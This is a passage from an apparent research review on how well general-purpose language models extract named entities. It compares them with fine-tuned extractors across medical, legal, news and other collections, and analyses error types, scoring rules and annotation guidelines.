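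*VotIE* (Evans, Silvano and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest figures, although the spans in its task are not strictly names. The task is to extract the details of votes from Portuguese council minutes, including who voted which way and what they voted on, which can take up several clauses. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 601 errors, 243 were spurious, 206 were boundary errors, 145 were missed mentions and only 7 were wrong types.

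Without examples, Gemini's F1 in that study was 52.3 when boundaries had to match exactly and 76.8 when an overlap was enough. Five examples raised the exact score by 11.8 points but the relaxed score by only 2.7. The model was already finding most of the right passages, so the examples seem to have helped mainly with where a span starts and ends. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for book titles and chemical compounds, where models struggled over whether to include an article or a long modifier. Adding examples to the prompt helped more than rewriting the instructions.

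One boundary error can be counted twice, as a missed mention and as a possible candidate. "Species", "tree" and "plant" were among the biodiversity mentions that models missed most often, but Volkanovska also found these words among the possible candidates, where the models had returned them as part of longer phrases.

### Missed mentions

In the climate papers, the models often failed to return an acronym as a separate mention when it followed the full name, such as "CMIP5" after "Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 5". A reader loses nothing, since both names refer to the same project, but the scorer counts each omission as a missed mention. The omission matters more if a program later searches the results for "CMIP5".

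Other omissions lose information. The systems in Vedula and colleagues missed phrases that describe a drug without naming it, such as "pressors", a class of drugs that raise blood pressure, and "over the counter stool softener". They also missed symptoms described in ordinary words rather than medical terms, such as "dark urine" and "hot flashes".

The language models of 2023 missed many mentions. In *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on NCBI Disease, a collection of medical abstracts with 960 gold mentions in its test set. With no examples or one in the prompt, the best result was 512 correct mentions. BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text and fine-tuned for this collection, got 863 right.

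Chen and colleagues list 97 "missing" entities for BioBERT and 812 for Llama 2, which got 148 right without examples. Each model's correct and missing counts add up to 960, so "missing" must include mentions that the model found but marked with the wrong boundary. The counts therefore measure each model's usable output, not how many diseases it overlooked altogether. A single example in the prompt raised Llama 2's correct mentions to 449, which means that much of its initial failure cannot have come from unfamiliarity with disease names.

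Newer models miss far fewer names, though omissions can still outnumber their other errors. In the international law texts, the annotator added 325 mentions that did not overlap with anything Claude had marked, about 4% of the total. The true figure may be higher, because someone who starts from a model's labels can easily overlook names the model missed.

### How the mix of errors changes

The mix of errors varies across texts, even for a single model. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, label existing collections, then compared the results with the gold annotation. They used a plain prompt, one based on a schema, and two from published methods, DiZiNER and EvoPrompt, which revise the instructions over several rounds.

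The table shows their results for BC5CDR, a biomedical collection covering only diseases and chemicals, and for part of CoNLL2003. Each cell gives an error type's share of all errors, with the estimated number of such errors per 100 gold mentions in brackets.

| Text, model and prompt | F1 | Missed | Spurious | Wrong type | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, gpt-oss, schema | 74.1 | 63.0% (25) | 18.5% (7) | 0.3% (0) | 18.2% (7) |
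| BC5CDR, gpt-oss, DiZiNER | 73.0 | 53.5% (20) | 12.3% (5) | 0.3% (0) | 33.9% (13) |
| BC5CDR, Qwen, DiZiNER | 69.6 | 49.3% (25) | 33.4% (17) | 0.6% (0) | 16.7% (8) |
| News, gpt-oss, schema | 85.0 | 27.2% (5) | 16.1% (3) | 28.5% (5) | 28.2% (5) |
| News, gpt-oss, EvoPrompt | 80.5 | 20.7% (5) | 18.9% (5) | 50.2% (12) | 10.2% (2) |
| News, gpt-oss, plain | 75.1 | 17.0% (6) | 43.1% (16) | 31.9% (12) | 8.0% (3) |

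The estimates follow from the shares and the F1, if each wrong type or boundary error pairs one prediction with one gold mention. Take the top row, and let e be the number of errors per gold mention. Missed mentions, wrong types and boundary errors make up 81.5% of the errors, and each of them uses up one gold mention, which leaves 1 − 0.815e correct predictions per gold mention. Adding the wrong predictions, which are 37% of the errors, brings the total number of predictions to 1 − 0.445e. With these numbers, the formula for F1 becomes

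0.741 = 2(1 − 0.815e) / (2 − 0.445e)

This gives e ≈ 0.40, or 40 errors per 100 gold mentions, of which 63%, or about 25, are missed mentions.

On BC5CDR, missed mentions are the largest group in every row, and wrong types hardly occur because a disease is hard to mistake for a chemical. On news, wrong types make up 28.5% to 50.2% of the errors. The number of types does not explain this difference. Merdjanovska and colleagues also tested OntoNotes, which has 18 types, and wrong types made up at most 9.3% of the errors there. The four news types may be harder to tell apart, since a place name can also stand for a government or a sports team.

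Shares can mislead when two prompts differ in their total number of errors. On news, the estimated number of wrong types is 12 per 100 gold mentions with both the plain prompt and EvoPrompt, but their share of errors rises from about a third to a half because spurious mentions fall from 16 to 5. The shares alone might suggest that EvoPrompt made the model worse at choosing types.

### Precise but incomplete output

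With the schema prompt on BC5CDR, the same calculation gives a precision of about 82% and a recall of about 68%. A reader who checked the output would find roughly four in five items correct, but could not tell from it that a quarter of the gold mentions are missing entirely.

The gap between precision and recall can be much wider. Vedula and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on small development sets, scoring word by word. Its precision was 97% and its recall 76% for drugs, compared with 90% and 58% for symptoms. A doctor reviewing the symptom list would reject one word in ten, but the list would also be missing about four in ten of the words that belonged on it.

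Precision does not measure missed names because it is calculated only from the items a model returned. A model can have high precision if it returns only the obvious names, such as "doxycycline", and omits descriptions such as "stool softener". To find what is missing, somebody has to read the source text without relying on the model's list.

Agreement statistics can also leave out missed names. Cohen's kappa measures how often two annotators agree after allowing for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.964 between Claude and the human annotator of the international law texts, but Skura and colleagues calculated it only on spans whose boundaries matched, where the two agreed on 7,250 of 7,451 labels. It therefore excludes all 325 missed mentions and every boundary error. The macro-averaged F1, which counts those errors and gives each entity type equal weight, was 0.753.

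The more familiar figure from that study, that the annotator accepted 89.6% of the mentions unchanged, is also incomplete. It is a percentage of the final gold mentions, so it doesn't count spurious mentions that the annotator deleted.

### When human judges side with the model

People who review predictions scored as errors often find them acceptable, sometimes because the scoring is too literal but more often because the gold annotation is incomplete. Tudor, Megyesi and Östling (2025), in *Prompting the Past*, give an example of overly literal scoring from an old newspaper whose scanned text reads "MATTEE.SON". The model answered "A. C. Matteson", which names the right man but does not match.

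In the study by Vedula and colleagues, two medical students reviewed a sample of errors from the best system for each task and judged that the system was right and the gold annotation wrong for 82% of the false positives for symptoms, 73% for diseases and 63% for drugs. The best scores for drugs and diseases came from BioBERT models trained on labelled text, so these errors probably do not all come from general-purpose models. Wrong gold labels can still lower a score substantially, since a system with a measured precision of 80% would have a true precision of about 95% if 73% of its false positives were right.

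The same reviewers sided with the system much less often on the words it missed, at only 2% for symptoms, 4% for diseases and 21% for drugs. Errors in the gold annotation therefore explain many spurious mentions but few missed ones. Correcting the precision also doesn't establish the true recall, because annotators who overlooked names that the system found probably overlooked others that the system missed too, and those appear in neither the annotation nor the system's output.

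One comparison was less favourable to GPT-4. Ashok and Lipton (2023), in *PromptNER*, took 100 sentences from five fields for which GPT-4's list of names differed from the gold list, and showed both lists to human judges without revealing which was which. The judges preferred GPT-4's list in 33% of cases and the gold list in 56%. On politics they preferred GPT-4's list by 60% to 15%, but on artificial intelligence they preferred the gold list by 65% to 30%. The judges ignored the names' types, so the results cannot be used to excuse a wrong type.

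*ToMMeR* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion about a detector that uses a language model's internal activity to find names without assigning types. It reports that on GENIA and the general-domain collection MultiNERD, most predictions counted as wrong under the benchmarks were genuine entities outside the scope of the annotation. A language model made the judgements, and five computer scientists checked a sample. On MultiNERD they agreed with the model 91.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.449. Such a gap is typical when nearly every item gets the same verdict, and it means that they agreed with the model much less on which spans to reject.

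Such judgements are also difficult to use as a defence because a correctly identified name can still be outside the scope of the task. A judge who is asked whether "fatigue" is a symptom will say yes, and the RareDis annotators would not have disputed it, but their guidelines excluded it. The extra names do little harm in a search index and may even be welcome, but if a common disease is added to a register of rare diseases, someone has to find and delete it, even if the model identified it correctly.

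## How far untrained models fall short on specialist text

In the widest recent comparison, a general-purpose model given no labelled examples scored on average 20 F1 points (out of 100) below an extractor trained on the same collection. The gap ranged from 0 to 35 points across collections, and the subject of the text predicted the size of the gap poorly.

### Thirteen collections, three systems

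*DiZiNER* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tests GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 13 collections and compares its strict F1 with published scores for the 2023 ChatGPT and for BERT models fine-tuned on each collection. The table shows eight of the 13.

| Collection | Text | Types | ChatGPT (2023) | GPT-5 mini | Fine-tuned BERT | BERT's lead over GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FabNER | manufacturing science | 12 | 15.3 | 29.5 | 64.2 | 34.7 |
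| ACE2005 | general | 7 | 26.6 | 54.0 | 87.3 | 33.3 |
| AnatEM | anatomy | 1 | 30.7 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 26.6 |
| BC4CHEMD | chemicals | 1 | 35.5 | 63.7 | 86.7 | 23.0 |
| GENIA | molecular biology | 5 | 41.6 | 56.5 | 73.3 | 16.8 |
| CoNLL2003 | news | 4 | 52.5 | 81.8 | 92.4 | 10.6 |
| BC2GM | genes | 1 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 80.9 | 7.9 |
| BroadTwitter | tweets | 3 | 61.8 | 59.2 | 58.6 | −0.6 |
| Average of all 13 | | | 37.1 | 62.3 | 82.1 | 19.8 |

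On average, ChatGPT scored 45 points below BERT, and GPT-5 mini narrowed the gap to 20. About a fifth of that gain comes from MIT-Movie, a collection of film queries, where the score rose from 5.3 to 73.3. ChatGPT could already answer many questions about films in 2023, so its low score there probably reflects trouble with the labels or the answer format.

Unfamiliar vocabulary cannot fully explain the shortfall, because the gap is only slightly larger on scientific text than on other text. GPT-5 mini trails BERT by an average of 21.9 points on the six scientific collections and 18.0 on the other seven. The second average rises to 21.1 without BroadTwitter, where BERT did unusually badly. Among individual collections, GPT-5 mini trails by 35 points on manufacturing science but by only 8 on gene names, which are highly specialist, and it trails by 33 on ACE2005, which is not specialist text.

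The number of entity types does not explain the pattern either. BC2GM and AnatEM each have a single type, yet the gap is 8 points on one and 27 on the other. ACE2005 unusually counts pronouns such as "he" as mentions, and Kim and Yoon link some of the errors there to pronouns and missing context. In the financial news that Lu and Huo studied, labelling a pronoun was a mistake.

BERT is now a modest baseline. Six newer trained extractors score between 78 and 83 on BroadTwitter, so GPT-5 mini's narrow win over BERT there reflects BERT's poor performance. On FabNER, the best trained extractor scores 85.4, 56 points above GPT-5 mini.

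GPT-5 mini is also a modest general-purpose model, and a different prompt can change the result. Kim and Yoon's own method, which rewrites the instructions wherever several models disagree, raises the average to 68.4. On BC5CDR, a collection covering diseases and chemicals, GPT-5 mini scored 62.8, while Merdjanovska and colleagues got 74.1 from gpt-oss-120b with a schema prompt. The two studies may have scored different parts of the collection, but that alone probably doesn't explain an 11-point gap.

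### The same pattern in German

Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in *NER-D*, which covers thirteen German collections from nine fields. Without examples, four models averaged between 43 and 51 under exact matching, with GPT-5.4 mini at 50.4. General text was not clearly easier than specialist text. For comparison, they fine-tuned three open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on each collection that was large enough.

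On Wikipedia biographies, GPT-5.4 mini scored 58.4 and the best fine-tuned model 85.6, a gap of 27 points. The gap was wider on agriculture, as expected for specialist text, at about 42 points (44.1 against 85.7). But on archaeology it was only about 20 points (47.6 against 68.1). The results on two medical collections were also unexpected. The models did much better on the one with seven entity types, all related to medication, than on the one with only three broad types (problem, treatment and test).

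GPT-5.4 mini scored highest, at 86.2, on 172 sentences about Switzerland with 13 entity types such as lake, mountain, canton and village. Its lowest score was 16.8, on documents about public services, where the types include conditions, deadlines and "signal words". Few of those are names in the ordinary sense, and even the best fine-tuned model reached only 36.9. Brinner and colleagues conclude that performance depends more on a collection's labels and annotation than on its field.

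### Abstracts on prion disease

Some of the most detailed figures for a narrow specialism are for prion diseases, which include CJD and GSS from the constructed sentence. *PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026) labels 6,955 mentions in 317 medical abstracts on prion disease, using 15 broad types that divide into 31 finer ones. The trained extractors learned from 247 of the abstracts, and all systems were scored on the other 70.

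PubMedBERT is a BERT model for biomedical text. W2NER is a trained extractor that classifies pairs of words, which also lets it handle names that contain, interrupt or overlap one another. The main test leaves out such names.

| System | Labelled training data | Precision, 15 types | Recall, 15 types | F1, 15 types | F1, 31 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2NER | yes | 84.2 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 80.5 |
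| PubMedBERT | yes | 81.9 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | no | 78.3 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 72.5 | 58.8 | 64.9 | 64.5 |
| GLiNER2, types defined | no | 67.6 | 59.4 | 63.3 | 54.3 |
| GLiNER2, type names only | no | 32.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 37.0 |

Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, beat GPT-5.4 but scored 10 points below W2NER. Its weakness is recall, which was 59.7% with the 31 finer entity types, compared with 80.1% for PubMedBERT. Its precision with those types was 80.1%, slightly above PubMedBERT's 78.9%.

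Some of that low recall may come from the prompt's instruction to omit a span if uncertain. A user who wants every name would leave that instruction out, and might see a different balance of errors. For scoring, a program matched each string to every place it occurred in the abstract, because the models returned strings without positions. This can credit a model with repeats it never listed. It can also penalise a model. If a model labels "CJD" as an unspecified prion disease, the program also applies that label to the "CJD" inside "variant CJD", where it is wrong.

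The averages hide large differences between types:

| Type | Mentions in the test set | PubMedBERT | GPT-5.4 | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sporadic CJD | 80 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| GSS | 16 | 66.7 | 64.3 | 56.3 |
| Symptom | 248 | 85.0 | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| Anatomical location | 223 | 88.3 | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Autopsy | 64 | 77.3 | 45.8 | 47.4 |
| Blood or biomarker test | 39 | 81.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 |
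| Complication | 19 | 83.3 | 27.3 | 0.0 |

The untrained models match the trained one on sporadic CJD, a rare disease that many doctors never see. They fall furthest behind on blood tests and complications, which any doctor would recognise. Under the guidelines, "CSF" (cerebrospinal fluid) counts as a test when a writer uses it as shorthand for one, and "died" counts as a complication. The last two rows are based on few mentions, but the differences there are far too large to come from one or two unlucky cases.

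GLiNER2 is a small model that looks for spans of text matching the entity types a user supplies. When Dao and colleagues gave it definitions as well as type names, its F1 on the broad types nearly doubled, from 32.7 to 63.3, almost matching GPT-5.4. Part of the gain came from one of the most common types, which has the obscure name "Generic_Prion" and covers prion diseases whose subtype the text doesn't specify. In the finer scheme, F1 for this type rose from 3.9 to 68.3 with a definition. But for electrical tests such as EEG, F1 fell from 70.4 to 14.3 when definitions were added.

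Every system did very poorly on names with a complicated structure. Some names contain another name, as the disease "corneal transplant-related CJD" contains the treatment "corneal transplant". Others are discontinuous, meaning that words outside the name interrupt it, as with "cerebellar symptoms" in "cerebellar and visual symptoms". On such names, F1 was 13.5 for W2NER, 5.8 for GPT-5.4 and 7.8 for the best untrained model. The recall figures imply that W2NER found 20 of 135 mentions and GPT-5.4 found 13. The answer format probably held the untrained models back, since they had to return exact strings from the text and an interrupted name does not appear there as a single string. Training didn't help much either, perhaps because the 247 training abstracts contain only 97 discontinuous names.

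### Agreement between annotators as a yardstick

Two annotators labelled the 70 test abstracts independently, and the F1 between their labels was 81.8 before they settled their differences. W2NER's F1 of 81.9 therefore appears to match human performance, and GPT-5.4 appears to fall 17 points short of it.

The 81.8 compares the two annotators with each other, while the systems' scores compare each system with the settled version. If each annotator marks 1,000 mentions and they share 818, their F1 is 81.8 and each has 182 mentions that the other lacks. If the settled version keeps the shared mentions and half of each annotator's other mentions, it also has 1,000, and each annotator matches 909 of them, for an F1 of about 91. By this estimate, W2NER is 9 points below a human and GPT-5.4 is 26 below. The estimate would be lower if the annotators often settled on an answer that neither had given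 at first.

Unlike the untrained models, the annotators had also labelled 20 pilot abstracts, discussed the results and revised the guidelines as they worked through the training set. A doctor who saw only the type definitions would be a fairer comparison for GPT-5.4, and would probably agree with the final labels less often than the two annotators agreed with each other.

### Legal text, where the gap almost closes

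The smallest credible gap between untrained and trained models is on international law texts. Skura and colleagues tested nine general-purpose models on these texts, giving each the full glossary of entity types. Without examples, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7, two points below XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of BERT that they had trained on 2,110 sentences. GPT-5.5 also beat Legal-BERT, a model built for legal text, which scored 82.0 after the same training.

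If all seven entity types count equally, GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than XLM-RoBERTa, 75.0 to 73.6. A trained extractor needs examples of each type, and the training set had only 58 mentions of standing court rules. On that type, GPT-5.5 scored 78.8, XLM-RoBERTa 64.3, and Legal-BERT 33.8. These scores are rough because the test set has just 18 such mentions, but the order is expected with so little training data.

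Newer models did not always score higher. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.7 and Opus 4.6 scored 79.3, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

The labels may inflate general-purpose models' scores, because the human annotator corrected drafts by Opus 4.6 and may have left some debatable boundaries unchanged. Even so, Opus 4.6 came fourth among the nine models when they were given no examples. The trained extractors learned from the same labels, so they could also have picked up any habits of Opus 4.6 in them.

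### When the gold annotation lists only the main names

Qian ran GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest model in any of these tests, on reports of cyberattacks. For the standard codes of software flaws, its recall was 89.9% and its precision 5.7%, for an F1 of about 11%. This is the reverse of the pattern on prion disease, where precision was high and recall low.

These codes are regular enough for a simple pattern search to find, but deciding which ones count is harder. The gold annotation lists only the main flaws in the attack a report describes, at most two per report, while the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash returned about 15 codes per report. The scorer also counts every mention the model returns as a separate prediction. An earlier audit of the same collection counted matches more narrowly and reported a precision of 67% to 72% for these codes. Qian attributes the difference to the scoring.

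A stronger model did only slightly better under these rules. GPT-6.1-Sol had a macro-averaged F1 of 68.4 on the names of hacker groups, against 67.5 for the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The comparison included no trained extractor, so it is unclear how much training would improve the low precision. An analyst who wanted to find every flaw mentioned in a report would consider the same output quite good.

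### How much depends on the scoring

The choice of scoring rule can change how models rank as well as their scores. Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, tested four models on 200 records from a Thai hospital. The records contain 5,700 gold mentions of eight entity types. The prompt included 66 example entities, so the results are few-shot. Under the loose scoring rule, a prediction is correct if it has the right type and overlaps a gold mention at all.

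| Model | Strict F1 | Loose F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 81.5 | 14.8 |
| MedGemma | 56.9 | 68.8 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 47.8 | 75.1 | 27.3 |

Qwen 3 trails Gemini by 25 points under one matching rule and by 8 under the other. It also trails MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, by 9 points under strict matching, but leads it by 6 under loose matching. MedGemma marked the boundaries of names correctly more often, but it returned fewer names, 3,750 compared with Qwen's 4,992.

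Some of the boundary errors are harmless, such as "Amlodipine 5mg" where the annotators marked only the drug. But the loose rule would also count "DM" (diabetes) as correct where the record has "T2DM" (type 2 diabetes).

The next step in the hospital's pipeline, in which a search program attached a SNOMED CT code to each extracted name, gives some indication of which ranking to trust. MedGemma was ahead again, with a strict F1 of 34.0 against 26.8 for Qwen. It kept a small lead, 44.4 to 41.7, when the scorer accepted partial overlaps and closely related codes. Qwen's advantage in finding approximately the right text disappeared once a program had to use the exact words.

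Tangchitnob and colleagues did not test the models under quite equal conditions. They developed their prompts on Gemini, which may have favoured it, and ran compressed versions of MedGemma and Qwen to fit their hardware. The annotators worked together rather than independently, so there is no inter-annotator agreement figure to compare with the models' scores.

### Test data seen in training

Some of the 13 collections in Kim and Yoon's comparison have been public, with their labels, for about 20 years. If a general-purpose model was trained on web text, its training data may include the test sentences and their answers. That would raise the model's score on those collections without helping it on a hospital's or a company's own documents, so the real shortfall would be larger than the published one.

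PrionNER is a partial check on whether memorised answers raise scores on the older collections. Its labels are too recent for GPT-5.4 to have learned them, although the abstracts were already public. GPT-5.4 trails the best trained extractor on PrionNER by 17 points, while GPT-5 mini trails BERT by 20 points on the older collections. If memorisation were raising the older scores, the gap should be wider on PrionNER, but it isn't. The models and tasks differ, so this is weak evidence against a large effect from memorisation.

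The Thai records come from a hospital's own files, so neither the text nor the labels are likely to have been on the web. This makes them a stricter test of whether models score well because they saw the data in training. Gemini's strict F1 of 73.3 on these records is well within the range of GPT-5 mini's scores on public English collections. The examples in the prompt will have helped, and Gemini's shortfall can't be calculated without a score from a trained extractor on the same records.

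### Mistakes in the gold annotation

Faulty labels can make the shortfall look larger than it is. Random annotation errors lower every system's score. But if annotators make the same mistake throughout a collection, a trained extractor learns it from the training documents and gets credit for repeating it in the test, while an untrained model is marked wrong for giving the correct answer.

Names that the annotators overlooked cannot account for the whole gap on prion disease. On the finer types, Gemma-4-31B had a precision of 80.1% and a recall of 59.7%. For every 100 gold mentions, it returned about 74 names, of which 60 matched the gold annotation and 15 did not, allowing for rounding. If all 15 were real names that the annotators had overlooked, there would be 115 gold mentions, Gemma would have found 74 of them, and its F1 would rise from 68.4 to about 79. Even on that generous assumption,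 it would have missed 40 of the names that the annotators did mark.

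## Telling apart missing knowledge, missing training and unwritten rules

In the prion abstracts, Gemma-4-31B matched a trained extractor on sporadic CJD but got none of the complications right. An untrained model can fall short like this because it lacks knowledge of the field's terms, has had too little training in extraction, or wasn't given the dataset's rules.

### What each explanation predicts

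Models learn vocabulary from text, and specialist terms are rare in most text. Hospital notes are full of shorthand, but they are private and mostly absent from the web. If "GSS" never appeared in a model's training text, the model cannot be expected to label it as a disease. High scores on medical exams are weak evidence that a model knows such shorthand, because exam questions are written in full sentences. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), which tests models on clinical jargon, cites a review of more than 500 studies of language models in medicine, only 5% of which used real patient data.

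The case for missing training is that extraction is an unusual request. The model has to return every name exactly as written, including the unimportant ones, and add nothing. Most people ask a chatbot for the main points. A model used to summarizing would leave out some names and tidy up the wording of others, even in a text it understood perfectly.

The third explanation is that annotation guidelines contain rules that even experts cannot work out from their knowledge of the subject. A neurologist who had not read the PrionNER guidelines would not guess that they count "died" as a complication, and would also score badly.

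The explanations predict different results when someone changes the prompt or the model. In the table, "domain pretraining" means further training on unlabelled text from the field.

| Change | If knowledge is missing | If training is missing | If rules are unwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| definitions of the field's terms | large gain | little gain | little gain |
| domain pretraining | large gain | little gain | little gain |
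| annotation guidelines | little gain | little gain | large gain where the rules are unusual |
| a few random examples | little gain | large gain | some gain |
| a few examples similar to the text | gain if they contain the missing terms | same gain as random ones | larger gain than random ones |
| fine-tuning on the dataset | large gain | large gain | large gain |

The last row is the same in every column, so a jump in F1 after fine-tuning doesn't identify the cause. Definitions also need care, because defining a term supplies knowledge ("GSS is an inherited prion disease"), while defining an entity type supplies part of the rules ("a sign is something a doctor can observe").

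### Five steps on one rare-disease collection

Xi and colleagues made most of these changes on RareDis, the collection that separates rare diseases from other diseases and signs from symptoms. They began with a basic instruction, then added, in order, textbook definitions of the entity types, their short rules against frequent mistakes, and labelled examples. Finally, they fine-tuned a model. They used GPT-4o for all the prompts and fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The scores for BioClinicalBERT, a BERT model for clinical text, come from an earlier study. All figures are F1 on 208 test documents.

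| Step | Model | Rare disease | Disease | Sign | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic prompt | GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.090 |
| + type definitions | GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.273 | 0.309 | 0.167 |
| + rules | GPT-4o | 0.702 | 0.314 | 0.278 | 0.230 |
| + best examples | GPT-4o | 0.776 | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.223 |
| fine-tuning | GPT-4o-mini | 0.837 | 0.702 | 0.541 | 0.614 |
| fine-tuning | BioClinicalBERT | 0.704 | 0.491 | 0.538 | 0.648 |

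The row for examples is slightly flattering, because it gives the best test score from several ways of choosing between 1 and 16 examples.

Defining rare diseases by a threshold, such as fewer than 200,000 people affected in the United States, did not help. Two one-sentence rules raised recall from 44% to 58% and also raised precision slightly. One told GPT-4o to treat abbreviations as separate names, and the other told it to leave out ordinary diseases. The abbreviation rule probably accounts for most of the gain in recall, since an instruction to leave things out should not raise it. GPT-4o needed to be told a convention for that gain, but it did not need to learn any medicine.

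For signs, the same additions lowered F1 from 0.392 to 0.278, probably because the annotators used "sign" more broadly than a textbook does. RareDis has 5,333 signs and only 396 symptoms. Of the 182 spurious symptoms that GPT-4o returned with a zero-shot prompt, 101 exactly matched a gold sign in the same document. One training text lists "vomiting, refusal to eat, progressive lethargy, and coma", and the annotators labelled only the refusal to eat and the lethargy as symptoms. The prompt defined a symptom as something only the patient can observe, but other people can see a child refuse to eat. GPT-4o seems to have been marked wrong for following the prompt's definition.

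The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o returned 212 symptoms, 30 of them correct, and that the gold data had 49 distinct symptoms. Without the 101 outputs that the annotators labelled as signs, F1 would have been 2 × 30 / (111 + 49) = 0.375 instead of 0.230. Confusion between the two labels therefore accounts for a little over a third of the F1 gap between GPT-4o and the fine-tuned model.

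The examples help to separate missing training from unwritten rules. For ordinary diseases, examples similar to the test document raised F1 from 0.314 to 0.518, while random examples barely helped. Both kinds show equally well what extraction looks like, so unfamiliarity with the task was probably not GPT-4o's main problem here. But similar documents are likely to mention related diseases, so they may have supplied vocabulary as well as rules. They also came from a pool of 729 labelled documents, which someone starting a new project would not have.

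Xi and colleagues also tested directly whether GPT-4o lacked the vocabulary, by adding disease definitions from Orphanet, a rare-disease database, to the prompt. A search program chose the definitions most similar to the test document. If GPT-4o had lacked the terms, the definitions should have helped most with rare diseases. Instead, adding two definitions lowered zero-shot F1 for rare diseases by 0.108. Adding one definition raised F1 for signs by 0.030 and lowered it for symptoms by 0.041. The search may have picked the wrong diseases, so this is only moderate evidence against the missing-knowledge explanation.

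GPT-4o-mini presumably knows less medicine than GPT-4o, but after fine-tuning it scored higher on all four types. Xi and colleagues do not report its score before fine-tuning, but it would probably have been lower than GPT-4o's. If so, fine-tuning improved the model by more than the table shows.

Even after training, GPT-4o-mini and BioClinicalBERT, two very different models, both scored only about 0.54 on signs. Some gold signs are long descriptions, such as "accumulation of a protein called alpha-synuclein in autonomic nerves", and scoring required an exact match. This remaining shortfall probably comes from labels that are hard for any system to reproduce, which none of the three explanations covers.

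### Similar abstracts with different rules

Comparing two collections on the same subject makes it easier to rule out missing vocabulary. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) added the original human guidelines to a minimal prompt for three biomedical collections. NCBI Disease and BC5CDR both cover diseases in abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, but NCBI Disease sorts the diseases into four types: specific diseases, classes of disease, composite mentions such as "breast and ovarian cancer", and modifiers, which are disease names that describe another noun. BioRED covers several kinds of biomedical entity. The table gives strict F1 without and with the guidelines.

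| Collection | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.55 |
| BC5CDR | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| BioRED | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

Adding the guidelines raised scores by about 25 points on NCBI Disease and by 5 or 6 on the other two datasets. GPT-5 scored 0.80 on BC5CDR without them, so it almost certainly knew the vocabulary in NCBI Disease, whose abstracts are similar. It could guess what counts as a disease in BC5CDR, but not when a disease name counts as a modifier in NCBI Disease. We would expect this pattern if the errors came from unwritten rules.

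A model also has to be able to apply the rules. With the guidelines in the prompt, the version of DeepSeek that reasons before answering scored 0.55 on NCBI Disease, while the version that does not scored 0.29. The written guidelines were also incomplete. GPT-5 at first skipped conditions that appeared in lists of a disease's features, and a new rule fixed most of those omissions. But revising the guidelines using ten labelled documents added only 1 to 3 points of F1 in most cases. Either ten documents reveal few of the missing rules, or much of the remaining shortfall has another cause.

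Unwritten rules also don't explain every failure. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each permitted answer, on text classification, which means labelling a whole text or pair of texts rather than finding names. Jev scored below the original method on 34 of 46 test sets from published papers. After reading the errors, Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of those 34 shortfalls mainly to a convention that the label's name does not reveal. In one case, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups, but Jev took the label literally.

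They then tested this diagnosis by adding to the questions 65 sentences that stated such conventions. The score rose by 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 points for questions that a search program had fully optimised. The sentences may have described the conventions badly, and results may differ between extraction and classification. Still, writing down a convention may recover few points even if the convention seems to explain an error.

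### Whether medical models do better

If general models fail because they lack medical knowledge, a medical model should beat a general one of the same size. Han and colleagues tested three such pairs on their Japanese case reports. The table gives F1 with partial matches accepted.

| Medical model / general model | Medical, zero-shot | General, zero-shot | Medical, fine-tuned | General, fine-tuned |
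|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B / Gemma-3-27B | 0.337 | 0.319 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Med42-70B / Llama-3.3-70B | 0.136 | 0.273 | 0.911 | 0.914 |
| SIP-jmed-13B / LLM-jp-3.1-13B | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.890 | 0.882 |

Before fine-tuning, only MedGemma beat its general counterpart, and Med42 scored half as high as Llama. Fine-tuning on 1,672 sentences added at least 57 points to the score of every model in the table, and the differences between counterparts were then below one point.

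MedGemma has more medical knowledge than Gemma. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that its smallest version answered 64.1% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, against 52.4% for the matching Gemma. But the medical training barely helped with these labels. Han and colleagues caution that the paired models differ in more than their medical text, and that training in English may help less with Japanese. Still, their two BERT models also showed no gain from medical text. After fine-tuning, the one trained on Japanese clinical records scored 0.836, and the one trained on Wikipedia scored 0.841.

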